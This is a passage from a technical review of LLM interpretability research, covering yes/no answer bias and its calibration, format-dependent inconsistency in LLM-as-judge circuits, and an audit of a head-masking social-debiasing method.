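Yu and colleagues tried neither a shifted decision threshold nor any other output correction on these questions. The separation column gives an indirect indication of what one would have achieved. Suppose that the model's scores for the two kinds of question follow bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves, measured in units of that width, is then

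$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{recall}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{share of wrong "Yes" answers})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Moving the threshold changes both shares but leaves $d'$ the same. For Llama, $d'$ barely changed on any of the three datasets, which is what one would expect if retraining had mostly moved the threshold. Under the same assumption, the best threshold for the original Llama would give about 77% accuracy on MuSiQue, slightly more than the retrained model reached.

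Qwen's separation on GSM8K rose more, from 0.61 to 0.73, so retraining may have recovered some information there. The figure is uncertain because Qwen's published accuracy is lower than its precision and recall imply, possibly because some of its replies were neither "Yes" nor "No".

To settle the matter, one could fit an offset to the original model's label logits, using a few questions of both kinds, and compare the resulting accuracy and AUC with those of the retrained model. If the results were equal, retraining would have had the same effect as an offset but taken more compute. A higher AUC after retraining would mean that the heads had been suppressing information about the right answer.

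The nearest available evidence comes from other yes/no questions. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) found a moderate bias toward "No" across 12 open models. Its correction works like batch calibration, but estimates the averages from 100 labelled questions, half with the correct answer "Yes" and half with "No". On four datasets covering arithmetic, reading comprehension and everyday knowledge, the correction raised the accuracy of the base Llama-3.1 8B by 6.6 to 28.9 points. The instruction-tuned version, which is closer to the models Yu and colleagues used, gained 0 to 5.8 points. Ordinary batch calibration did almost as well on most of these datasets.

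### Answering No for lack of knowledge

In November 2025, Song, Yu and Yoon, three of the researchers behind the attention score, studied the bias through the models' outputs in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*. They sorted the questions from seven datasets by what each model knew. For short-answer questions, they asked for the answer directly and let the model reply "Unanswerable". For yes/no questions, they had the model choose between a statement, its negation and "I don't know", and kept only the questions on which it made the same choice in three shuffled orders. This gave three groups for each model: questions it answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and those it said it could not answer.

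They then measured how much more accurate the model was when the correct answer was "No" than when it was "Yes". The table shows this bias toward "No" in percentage points. In the last column, the model chose between two full statements instead of answering "Yes" or "No".

| Model | Known | Wrongly known | Unknown | Unknown, choice of statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 9.9 | 30.8 | 63.8 | -15.4 |
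| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.5 | 56.4 | 83.0 | 26.4 |
| Mistral 7B | -15.0 | -6.1 | 5.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 6.6 | 27.1 | -15.6 |

All four models leaned most toward "No" on the questions they could not answer. The middle group is harder to interpret because a model that treats a wrong answer as correct should reject both the right answer and a different wrong one, so its "No" answers may not reflect bias.

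If the bias is stronger on unknown questions, one offset can't correct both groups. But a larger tilt toward "No" on unknown questions doesn't prove that the bias is stronger there. The made-up example below compares two cases, both with weaker evidence on unknown questions. The score is the logit of "Yes" minus that of "No". The bias is -0.75 on all questions in the first case, while in the second it is 0 on known questions and -2 on unknown ones.

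| Question | Right answer | Evidence | Score, constant bias | After adding 0.75 | Score, varying bias | After adding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | +1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Known | No | -1 | -1.75 | -1 | -1 | 1 |
| Unknown | Yes | +0.5 | -0.25 | 0.5 | -1.5 | 0.5 |
| Unknown | No | -0.5 | -1.25 | -0.5 | -2.5 | -0.5 |

Before any correction, both models answer the two known questions correctly and wrongly answer "No" to the two unknown ones. If the bias is constant, a single offset makes all four answers right. If it varies, an offset that corrects both unknown answers makes a known one wrong, so no single offset gets more than three right.

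Song and colleagues report answers but not logits, so their results can't fully distinguish a constant bias from one that varies between groups of questions. Mistral's answers are some evidence that the bias varies, since they tilted toward "Yes" on known questions and slightly toward "No" on unknown ones, and a constant bias would not normally reverse direction. A better test would fit a separate offset for each group and check on held-out questions whether these beat a single offset. The groups come from the model's own replies, so the test requires extra runs and label probabilities but no access to the network's internals.

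### The form of the question

The difference between the last two columns shows how much the bias depends on the form of the answer. Llama and GPT-4o were biased toward "No" on unknown yes/no questions, but away from it when they chose between statements that meant the same as "Yes" and "No". Listing "Yes" and "No" as options A and B also reduced the bias in most cases for every model except Mistral. Song and colleagues conclude that the models are biased more toward the negative word than toward the negative judgement.

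*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* likewise attributes the effect to the word "No". But *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found evidence of a bias toward negative judgments as well as toward the word. The models it tested judged texts negative more often than people did, even when the letters K and L stood for the answers, and they had an additional preference for "No".

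Giving the models supporting text lowered their bias toward "No" on unknown questions, from 63.8 to 16.6 points for Llama and from 83.0 to 41.1 for Qwen. Allowing them to reply "Unanswerable" also reduced the bias, but Qwen withdrew 60% of its correct "No" answers on known questions along with 94% of its "No" answers on unknown ones.

Asking the models to reason step by step raised the tilt on unknown yes/no questions from 27.1 to 41.9 points in GPT-4o and from 5.5 to 33.2 in Mistral, but lowered it by 10 points in Llama and 4 in Qwen. Song and colleagues report that reasoning generally amplifies negative bias, which they define as half the difference in tilt between the two forms of question. Qwen's bias rose by that definition, but only because its tilt fell more when it chose between statements than when it answered yes/no questions.

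*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models still have an extreme preference for "Yes" and others for "No". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the possible causes by asking ten models whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it, in both orders of the options and with neutral labels. On a scale from -1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning leaned toward the word "no" by 0.70. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed almost no preference for either word, but favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42 when the letters A and B stood for the answers. An offset fitted to its yes/no replies would be close to zero and miss this preference.

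### What the attention scores showed about knowledge

The link between bias and knowledge came from sorting questions by the model's behaviour. In the 2024 study, Yu and colleagues deliberately searched for heads on questions the model could answer, which excluded the group where the later study found the strongest bias toward No. An appendix examined wrong refusals on other questions, but it too sorted the questions by the model's free-form replies.

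*A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* examines attention only after these behavioural experiments. It averages the negative attention score over tokens, which removes the direct effect of question length.

| Model | Known | Wrongly known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 5.88 | 5.74 | 5.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.95 | 2.00 | 2.07 |

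In Qwen and Mistral, the score rises with the bias, though only slightly in Mistral. In Llama, the score falls as the bias grows from 9.9 to 63.8 points. These scores are totals over all heads, so a few heads might still follow the bias more closely. But someone using Llama's scores to predict its wrong "No" answers would have expected the fewest on the unknown questions, where the bias was greatest.

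## Judges whose scores change with the answer format

Judges can also change their answers when only the form of the question changes. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Gemma-3-12B, an open model, rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers trace such inconsistencies to the end of the computation, where the model turns a finished judgment into the requested kind of answer. If that is right, a separate correction for each answer format should be enough, and researchers should be able to read the judgment before the model formats it.

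The example is weak evidence of inconsistency, because a 3 and a "No" are compatible if the model calls sentences similar only when it scores them above 3. Human annotators had given the pair at least 4, so both answers understate its similarity.

Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024), in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, found broader evidence of inconsistency when they had GPT-3.5 and four open models, all since superseded, score texts for harmlessness, helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. Yes/no verdicts agreed poorly with ten-point ratings on all four criteria, while five-point and ten-point ratings agreed better. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the scores themselves, so a judge that ranked the texts identically in two formats but was harsher in one would still do badly.

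Changing only the numbers on a scale can change a judge's scores. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) reports that changing the scale's format, range or sign shifted normalised scores by about 0.10 on average and moved roughly 20% of texts into another category. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) also found that numerical scales were not interchangeable after normalisation, although the effect varied between tasks.

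### Tracing what separates a high rating from a low one

Feldhus and colleagues studied two Gemma-3 models, two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B, which range from 7 to 27 billion parameters. The models judged whether sentences were grammatical (CoLA), whether one sentence followed from another (MNLI), how similar two sentences were (STS-B), how helpful a chatbot's response was (RewardBench) and how positive a review was (Yelp).

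For each task they built pairs of prompts with the same wording and the same number of tokens but inputs that deserved opposite ratings, such as a five-star and a one-star review. The quantity to explain was the difference in expected rating between the two prompts:

$$R(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{5} r\,P(r \mid x)$$

The expected rating, an average weighted by the model's probabilities, reflects small changes that may not alter the rating the model prints. If the probabilities of "3" and "4" change from 60% and 40% to 55% and 45%, the model still prints 3, but its expected rating rises from 3.40 to 3.45.

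They then estimated how much each connection inside the network contributed to the difference. An edge runs from one component, the sender, to a later one, the receiver, and may also cross from one token to another. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sender's outputs on the two prompts, the edge's score is roughly

$$(S_1 - S_2)\cdot \nabla R$$

where $\nabla R$ measures how strongly the expected rating responds to a small change at the receiver. One backward pass through the network gives these gradients for every receiver, so the researchers don't have to patch each edge separately. For edges between tokens, the score also includes the attention weight. A sign factor keeps the scores comparable whether the first or second prompt deserves the higher rating.

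Like activation patching, this method misses any push toward "No" that is the same on both prompts, because $S_1 - S_2$ is then zero. But such a push could explain why a model gives a 3 in one format and a "No" in the other.

The pairs used for tracing also leave out borderline cases in the middle of the scale, where format is most likely to change the verdict. The similarity task, for instance, used only sentence pairs that people had scored 4 or higher, or 2 or lower.

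### Shared and format-specific components

Feldhus and colleagues traced a second circuit for each task, using a question such as "Is this review positive?" instead of the rating scale. They call the part found in both circuits the Latent Evaluator and the parts found in only one the Task Formatters. Using these names assumes what the split is supposed to show, so "shared" and "format-specific" are safer terms.

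The grammar-task analysis covered 17 attention heads in Gemma-3-12B. The rating and yes/no circuits shared three of them, while nine appeared only in the rating circuit and five only in the yes/no circuit. Merging the shared parts for grammar, inference and similarity left mostly whole feed-forward layers. Three of the five models had no shared heads.

The positions of the heads fit poorly with the proposed order, in which the model judges first and formats afterwards. The rating-specific heads should then come later than the shared ones, but the three shared heads are in layers 45 to 47, the last three of the network, and the nine rating-specific heads are in layers 6 to 44. The shared feed-forward layers may do the judging earlier, but that would leave the late position of the shared heads unexplained. Four of the nine rating-specific heads are shared heads on the similarity task, so whether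 a head counts as rating-specific depends on the task.

Other measurements do show the formats separating late. On the similarity task, the rating and yes/no circuits overlap through the middle layers and diverge in the final ones. Near the output, the logit lens shows number words for the rating format and words such as "true" and "false" for the yes/no format. But any model that answers with numbers in one format and words in another must process them differently near the output, so the divergence doesn't show that the inconsistency in scores begins there.

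### Restoring edges and removing components

To test whether a circuit is sufficient, Feldhus and colleagues ran the model on the second prompt of a pair and restored the highest-scoring edges to their values from the first. With $k$ edges restored, the share of the difference recovered is

$$\frac{R_k - R_2}{R_1 - R_2}$$

In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, 200 or fewer edges recovered nearly all of the difference. On the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, 100 of the roughly 1.46 million candidate edges recovered 95% of the difference in the median pair. Randomly chosen edges recovered almost none of it.

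In two of the four exceptions, Gemma-3-12B on chatbot responses and on reviews, recovery stayed near zero. In the other two, Llama's recovery was slow on inference and never exceeded about 40% on reviews.

Each restored value comes from a complete run on the first prompt, so an edge near the output already includes the results of earlier layers. The small numbers of edges therefore don't show that those edges produce the judgment on their own. In Gemma-3-27B, five edges were enough for chatbot responses, which Feldhus and colleagues attribute partly to causal effects being concentrated in a few deep layers.

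They next tested whether the model uses the shared components specifically for judgment or for everything it does. They set those components to zero and tested the model's knowledge. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads and feed-forward layers, using three different random selections. The table shows accuracy on clinical knowledge questions.

| Model | Shared components removed | Intact model | Without them | Random removal |
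|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 feed-forward layers | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 feed-forward layers | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 feed-forward layers | 79% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 feed-forward layers | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 feed-forward layers | 79% | 82% | 80% |

Removing the shared components lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 30 points, but removing random components lowered it by almost twice as much, so the loss does not show that the shared components store medical knowledge. Across five knowledge tests, removing the shared components was less harmful than random removal in four of the models, with one small exception in Llama. However, there were only three random trials, and the standard deviation across them was 31 points for Qwen2.5-14B.

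In Gemma-3-12B, judgment isn't cleanly separate from knowledge. Removing only its three shared heads lowered clinical accuracy to 63%, while removing three random heads had no effect. The clinical questions test judgment as well as knowledge, because the model must choose among several answers. Feldhus and colleagues therefore added a test of pure recall, in which the model completes a factual statement. Removing all the shared components lowered recall in Gemma-3-12B from 60% to 50%, compared with 63% after random removal. In Gemma-3-27B, recall fell from 59% to 46%, compared with 62% after random removal, so its judgment isn't cleanly separate from its knowledge either.

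Feldhus and colleagues found evidence that judgment depends on the shared components. When they replaced the shared edges one by one with values from the opposite prompt, performance eventually collapsed on every rating task they tested. In the knowledge tests they zeroed whole components instead, so the effects of the two interventions are hard to compare.

### Moving a judgment from one format to the other

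The most direct test of the late-formatting account transfers activations between formats. Feldhus and colleagues recorded the shared components' activations while a model gave a high rating, then inserted them into a yes/no prompt about an input that the model would normally reject. If the shared components carry the judgment in a form that both formats use, the answer should change from "No" to "Yes" (or to "Entailment" in the inference task). The table shows how often it did, with asterisks marking results from 26 pairs or fewer.

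| Model | Grammar | Inference | Similarity | Reviews | Chatbot responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100%* | 99% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25%* | 4% | – | 0% | 22%* |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15% | 4% | 50% | 0% | 8%* |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92%* | 4% | 5% | 31% | 41% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 5%* |

The results for Qwen2.5-7B are strong evidence that its shared components can carry a verdict from one answer format to another. The model answered in the vocabulary of the new prompt and never printed "5". But the transfer changed most answers in only seven of the 24 combinations, and in another 11 it changed fewer than one in ten.

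Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the format-specific components. The inference task has three possible answers, and in Gemma-3-27B the late components spread their support across all three, so the transferred judgment may not favour any one answer enough. That doesn't explain why the transfer also failed in the same model on grammar and reviews, which have two answers. For chatbot responses and reviews, they suggest that formatting becomes more selective in larger models. The transfer test can't refute their account if every success counts as evidence for a shared judgment and every failure as evidence of selective formatting.

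They acknowledge that a failed transfer could also mean that the shared components encode the judgment differently in each format. Their steering experiment helps decide between these explanations. For each shared component, they averaged the difference between its outputs on high-rated and low-rated inputs, and added twice this average while the model rated the similarity of other sentence pairs. They took the difference from a rating task on another subject in one condition, and from the yes/no version of the similarity task in the other. The table shows the mean expected rating.

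| Model | No steering | Direction from another rating task | Direction from yes/no prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.86 | 4.95 | 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.04 | 4.97 | 3.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.40 | 4.72 | 2.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.94 | 4.98 | 3.01 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.71 | 4.66 | 3.70 |

A direction taken from ratings of grammar or inference raised the similarity ratings almost to the maximum. A direction taken from yes/no questions about similarity had little effect on the ratings or lowered them, except in Llama, where it raised them slightly. In Gemma-3-12B, the yes/no direction did no better than random directions of the same length.

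The model was producing a rating in both versions, so the same formatting stage was at work and only the source of the direction differed. Feldhus and colleagues see this failure as further evidence of a separate formatting stage, but it more naturally suggests that the shared components represent a judgment differently when the model is asked for a yes-or-no answer than when it is asked for a rating. If so, part of the inconsistency arises before the final stage.

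Transferring activations from a yes/no prompt into a rating prompt also gave mixed results. The expected rating rose for most pairs in 17 of 24 combinations, but the printed rating seldom reached 4 or 5. On grammar, Qwen2.5-7B's ratings fell for 98% of pairs, even though the transferred verdict was positive.

### Reading the judgment before it is formatted

If the judgment is stable and only the formatting is fragile, a score taken from the shared components should be at least as good as the model's answer. Feldhus and colleagues tested this with one attention head per model. They trained a rotation of the head's output so that swapping its first coordinate between two runs would also swap the model's rating. They used that coordinate as the score, without any human labels. They compared it with the printed rating, the expected rating and a probe (a linear model fitted to the internal state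 using human labels). The table shows the rank correlations with human labels, averaged over the five models.

| Score | Similarity | Reviews | Chatbot responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed rating | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Expected rating | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Probe fitted to human labels | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Single internal coordinate | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.39 |

One coordinate of one head contains an impressive amount of the judgment, but it has little practical use as a score. The expected rating, which needs only the output probabilities, beat it in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and both exceptions were in Llama.

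Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had earlier found similar results in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*. They measured how often a judge scored the better of two responses higher, averaged over ten benchmarks. For the model Phi-4, printed ratings on a ten-point scale reached 74%, expected ratings 80%, and internal probes 79% or 80%, depending on the training data. Probes helped more with Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging, which reached 66% with printed ratings and 73% with probes. Prometheus didn't follow the prompts that the two probability-based scores require.

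None of these comparisons tests the repair that the late-formatting account suggests. Feldhus and colleagues took all four scores from rating prompts, so their results don't show whether the internal coordinate gives an input the same score under a yes-or-no prompt. They also didn't measure whether any intervention made the two formats agree more often, or fit a recalibration as a control.

An adequate test would compare two methods fitted to the same labelled examples. For the first, researchers would fit a separate threshold or increasing map to each format's output scores. For the second, they would fit one map from the internal coordinate and use it for every format. The internal method would pass if its verdicts on new inputs agreed better across formats without being less accurate. It could also need fewer labels, since one map would replace several.

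Needing fewer human-scored examples could matter. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared two corrections fitted to such examples. A simple linear correction did better overall with 100 examples, while a flexible one that reshapes the whole distribution did better on every measure with 1,500. A user with several answer formats would need a separate set of examples for each. But a user who controls the prompt could more easily ask for ratings throughout and choose a cut-off for "similar".

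### Comparing the rankings from outside

The choice of where to correct may not require any localisation. Suppose the model forms one judgment $j(x)$, and both the expected rating $R$ and the yes/no score $s$ (the logit of "Yes" minus that of "No") increase with it:

$$R = f(j), \qquad s = g(j), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = g\big(f^{-1}(R)\big)$$

The two scores then rank all inputs in the same order, and an offset on the yes/no logits can set the cutoff between "No" and "Yes" at any chosen rating. A user can check whether the rankings match by collecting both scores for the same inputs. In the made-up example below, the user wants a "Yes" for every rating above 3.5.

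| Sentence pair | Expected rating | Yes/no score, same order | Yes/no score, different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 3.9 | -0.4 | -1.2 |
| C | 3.0 | -1.2 | -0.4 |
| D | 1.4 | -3.0 | -3.0 |

In both cases, the model wrongly answers "No" to pair B. If the order is the same, adding 0.8 to the logit of "Yes" corrects B and leaves C at "No". If the order differs, any offset that produces "Yes" for B also produces "Yes" for C, so correcting B while keeping C at "No" requires more information than the yes/no score.

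Work on calibrating judges supports this use of rankings. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) reports that 14 of 17 calibration methods significantly reduced a judge's error, while the median rank correlation with human scores stayed at 0.494. Such methods could correct for a difference in scale between two answer formats, but not for a difference in how the formats rank inputs.

The comparison has to use graded scores, because verdicts alone produce too many ties. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score the same 15,406 responses in several formats. With accept/reject verdicts, the top score was tied for 77% to 78% of prompts. How this format compared with the others also depended on the rank statistic. It was best for two of the judges by Kendall's $\tau_b$, which partly discounts ties, but worst for two by $\tau_a$, which gives tied pairs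 no credit. Gondara and colleagues point out that using the probabilities of the verdicts would make the scores almost continuous.

Matching rankings would justify a correction to the outputs, but they wouldn't prove that the formats share a circuit. Two separate computations could give the same order because both are accurate. Agreement on inputs that people scored equally would be stronger evidence, since it would suggest that the formats share errors as well as correct judgments. Even a shared judgment could be wrong, for example because it follows a surface cue such as length.

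Rankings that differ between answer formats would be harder to interpret. Some of the disagreement is noise, which the user can estimate by rewording the rating question and comparing the two sets of ratings. The rest could come from the evaluation or from the formatting, and the user can't tell which from the output scores alone. The localisation would be most useful here, because interventions on the internal states could distinguish the two.

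Some puzzling rankings don't require such a search. Girrbach and colleagues compared the scores of Qwen3 14B with a reference ranking by GPT-5-Mini. The correlation with the reference was -0.15 for the model's expected ratings, but 0.41 for its probability of "Yes" and 0.40 for the ratings it printed on a ten-point scale. The printed ratings show that the model could express a useful judgment as a number, so the problem was how the expected rating was calculated from token probabilities. Comparing the outputs was enough to find this problem without a probe of the model's internal state, which reached a correlation of 0.46 with one training set and 0.37 with another.

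## An audit of attention heads said to carry social bias

Some researchers trace social bias to individual attention heads. They score each head by how much it contributes to unfair answers, remove the highest-scoring heads and measure whether the model becomes fairer. UniBias treats label bias in much the same way, so a weakness in this procedure could affect UniBias too. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) audits one such method, DiffHeads, on two models. Removing the selected heads did not make the answers fairer in any of the valid tests.

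### How DiffHeads selects heads

In *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to choose between social groups, for example by saying whether men or women are more trustworthy. The models gave unfair answers 52% of the time on average when told to answer directly, but only 9% of the time when asked to reason step by step. Han and colleagues based their debiasing method, DiffHeads, on this difference. They proposed that a few heads produce the unfair answers and stay largely inactive while the model reasons.

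The method labels answers from both prompts as fair or unfair, then scores every head on every answer:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\big[\,o_{h,r}\cdot \bar v\,\big]_+^2$$

Here $R$ is the set of tokens in the answer, $o_{h,r}$ is what head $h$ adds to the running state at token $r$, and $\bar v$ is a reference vector taken from the answer's first tokens. The brackets replace negative values with zero. A head scores high if it pushes the state toward the answer the model gave. The formula has no term for social groups, so any link to bias comes from comparing a head's scores on the two sets of answers. DiffHeads picks heads that rank near the top for unfair answers but not for fair ones, and sets their output to zero.

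The table shows the percentage of unfair answers under the direct prompt. In the two-turn version, the user names the groups in a second message.

| Model and version | Intact | Random heads removed | Selected heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, one turn | 57.9 | 68.1 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one turn | 31.7 | 27.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two turns | 47.5 | 65.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two turns | 83.1 | 85.3 | 53.6 |

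These are large reductions, and removing random heads did not produce them. But Llama's accuracy also fell, from 86.3% to 82.1% on mathematical problems and from 58.8% to 52.1% on knowledge questions, while Qwen lost about two points on each.

A preliminary experiment in the same study fits the explanation less well. Removing heads associated with unfair answers changed Qwen's unfairness by up to 18 points under the direct prompt, but by up to 60 points when the model reasoned step by step. If those heads were inactive during reasoning, removing them should have had little effect there. Han and colleagues describe both changes as increases, although their measure doesn't record the direction of a change.

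### What counts as unfair

A judge model labelled the answers. Its instructions defined an answer as fair if it refused to choose or gave a fair explanation, and as unfair if it chose one group or contained other unfair content. A model that chose men for half the traits and women for the other half would therefore be labelled unfair every time, even if it chose at random. So the measure reflects a tendency to choose rather than decline more than it reflects a preference for one group.

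Label bias is easier to study because the possible answers are fixed tokens and one of them is right. Researchers can compare the label logits without needing a judge or having to account for differences in answer length. But in both cases, a head that seems to carry the bias may be responding to something else that tends to occur with it.

### A correlation with length that failed an experiment

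Alam asked Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 60 questions of this kind under both prompts, with a persona that encouraged unfair answers. A simple rule labelled an answer unfair if it chose one group and fair if it declined or hedged. The difference between the prompts reappeared. Among the answers the rule could classify, 80% of Qwen's were unfair under the direct prompt and 23% with reasoning. For Llama, the figures were 78% and 17%.

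Unfair answers also tended to be short, since naming a group takes fewer words than explaining a refusal. Qwen's unfair answers averaged 35 tokens and its fair ones 105. To test whether the scores only reflected length, Alam built two maps of each network. For the first, Alam subtracted each head's average score on fair answers from its average on unfair ones. For the second, Alam ignored the labels and compared long answers with short ones. The two maps correlated at -0.950 in Qwen and -0.768 in Llama, so the heads that scored higher on unfair answers were largely those that scored lower on long ones.

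This correlation doesn't prove that the heads respond to length. Suppose half the answers are unfair and every unfair answer is shorter than every fair one. Both comparisons then divide the answers into the same two groups, and one map is the exact negative of the other. The correlation would be -1 even if the heads responded only to fairness.

To separate unfairness from answer length, Alam put the same questions to Qwen with two more prompts. One asked for a choice and a detailed explanation, the other for one short sentence. These prompts produced the long unfair answers and short fair answers that the first data lacked. Alam then measured the score of the ten heads already selected on the new answers. The score still correlated with length at -0.758 across all four prompts, but the pattern within each prompt was different.

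| Prompt (number of answers) | Correlation with the unfair label | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Terse (60) | +0.725 | -0.025 |
| Verbose (60) | +0.387 | -0.277 |
| Direct (60) | +0.780 | -0.679 |
| Step by step (40) | +0.615 | +0.224 |

Within the terse prompt, length explained only 1% of the variation in the score. Alam calls this decisive, but the terse answers averaged ten tokens and had little room to vary in length, which would weaken any correlation. The differences between prompts are better evidence that the score is not a simple response to length. The estimated effect of the prompt on the score was positive for both the terse answers and the step-by-step answers (about 384 tokens), but negative for the verbose answers, which were in between (about 165).

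Which of the four prompts the model received explained 64% of the variation, while length and the fairness label together explained 52%. This matters for DiffHeads because its fair and unfair answers come largely from different prompts. In Alam's Qwen data, the direct prompt produced 48 of the 57 unfair answers but only 12 of the 43 fair ones. A head that responds to the instruction would therefore appear to respond to unfairness. The experiment can't show which feature of the prompts matters, because the wording, the position of the instruction and the answer format all changed together.

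### Fairness or the mention of a group

The score correlated with the fairness label under every prompt, so the heads seem to distinguish choices from refusals. But among the terse answers, the label almost always matched whether the answer named a group. All 47 unfair answers named one, while 12 of the 13 fair answers named none, because they rejected the premise with phrases such as "not determined by gender". Part of this overlap follows from the labelling rule, under which an answer can be unfair only if it contains a group's name. Together with length, the mention of a group explained 53% of the variation in the score, and the fairness label explained 55%. It would therefore be hard to tell whether a head responds to stereotyping or only to the words "men" and "women".

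Two explanations are non-identifiable if the available data would look the same under both. To distinguish them here, researchers would need a different kind of answer, such as refusals that name both groups, rather than more of the same. They could also compare the model's probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

Interventions don't always identify a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms passed causal tests on the same network. Someone who only wants a working repair could accept any of these explanations, but the explanations might imply different behaviour on new inputs.

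### Removing the selected heads

Alam next removed heads and asked each model 80 new questions. Because Han and colleagues don't fully specify the reference vector, Alam tried two versions, one taken from the final layer and one from the same layer as each head. The two versions led to different sets of ten heads, with only two heads in common.

To check whether the experiment could detect an effect, Alam also removed a reverse set of heads, which ranked high for fair answers but not for unfair ones. The table shows how many answers changed.

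| Model | Reference vector | Selected heads: became fair | Selected heads: became unfair | Reverse set: became fair | Reverse set: became unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Final layer | 1 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen | Same layer | 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Llama | Same layer | 3 | 11 | 0 | 13 |
| Llama | Final layer | excluded | excluded | 0 | 16 |

In every valid test, more answers became unfair than became fair. Removing the selected heads with the same-layer reference, which Alam considers the main version, raised Qwen's share of unfair answers from 76% to 87%. That increase was statistically significant, but the changes in the other two valid tests of selected heads were not.

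Removing the reverse set almost always turned refusals into choices. Alam takes this as evidence that the experiment was sensitive enough to detect a real effect, and that the experiment's small size therefore doesn't explain the lack of improvement.

For each model, Alam also removed ten random sets of heads as controls, matched to the selected heads by layer. Nine of Qwen's ten sets left enough classifiable answers to count, and with these sets removed, the share of unfair answers ranged from 64% to 100%, compared with 76% in the intact model. Removing one random set eliminated all 19 of Qwen's refusals, more than removing the reverse set did. The reverse set is therefore weak evidence that the score finds heads responsible for refusing in Qwen. The evidence is better in Llama, where removing the original reverse set raised the share of unfair answers above the range of the eight usable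 random sets.

Two other random sets raised Qwen's refusals from 19 to 27, and both increases were statistically significant. None of the selected or reverse sets lowered the unfairness rate, but Alam's abstract wrongly extends this finding to every tested set. The exceptions strengthen the audit because they show that the experiment could detect an improvement. They also show that one random control establishes little, since a single draw could have raised or lowered unfairness.

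### Broken answers that look fairer

Alam excluded the result of one test that seemed to confirm DiffHeads. With the final-layer reference, removing the selected heads lowered Llama's share of unfair answers by 12.7 points, from 71% to 58%, but 25 of the 80 answers (31%) became unclassifiable.

The published share implies that 32 of the remaining 55 answers were unfair and 23 were fair. If all 25 unclassifiable answers would otherwise have been unfair, the true share would be 57 out of 80, or 71%, the same as in the intact model. Counting them as "not unfair" would instead give 40% and make the damage look like a large improvement.

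On an earlier set of 100 questions, removing one random set of heads from Qwen reduced unfair answers from 98 to 80. However, 18 answers could no longer be classified, and 97.6% of the other 82 were unfair, compared with 98.0% before. Many answers contained doubled words, such as "the the".

Han and colleagues' judge could only label answers fair or unfair, so it may have counted some garbled answers as fair. Llama still solved 82% of the mathematical problems after the removal, which makes a general breakdown unlikely, but the quality of its answers to the fairness questions could still have dropped.

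Label bias poses a similar problem, since an ablation that leaves a classifier guessing evenly among the labels looks like a perfect repair on any measure that only counts how often it gives each label.

### What the audit leaves open

The audit is a single preprint. Alam selected heads using 60 questions, compared with 2,516 in the original study by Han and colleagues. Alam also ran both models in compressed 4-bit form. The labelling rule agreed with Alam's judgments on 87% of 120 answers, but no second person checked those judgments. The experiment on length covered only Qwen. Han and colleagues don't say how many heads to remove, so removing a different number, or interpreting the reference vector differently, might have reproduced their result.

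The random controls also don't fully explain the original result. Alam's most favourable random sets of heads lowered the share of unfair answers by about 12 percentage points in Qwen and 11 in Llama. In the one-turn version, DiffHeads lowered it by 21 points in Qwen and 29 in Llama. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but a lucky choice of heads seems unlikely to explain reductions that large in both models.

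The location of the heads is also in dispute. Han and colleagues looked for them in the last layer, and *Attention Speaks Volumes* (2025) reports that bias concentrates in roughly the last third of a model's layers. But using the same-layer reference, Alam found only about half as much of the contrast in the last four layers as chance would predict. *Attention Speaks Volumes* scores whole layers by their attention, so the two methods may be measuring different things.

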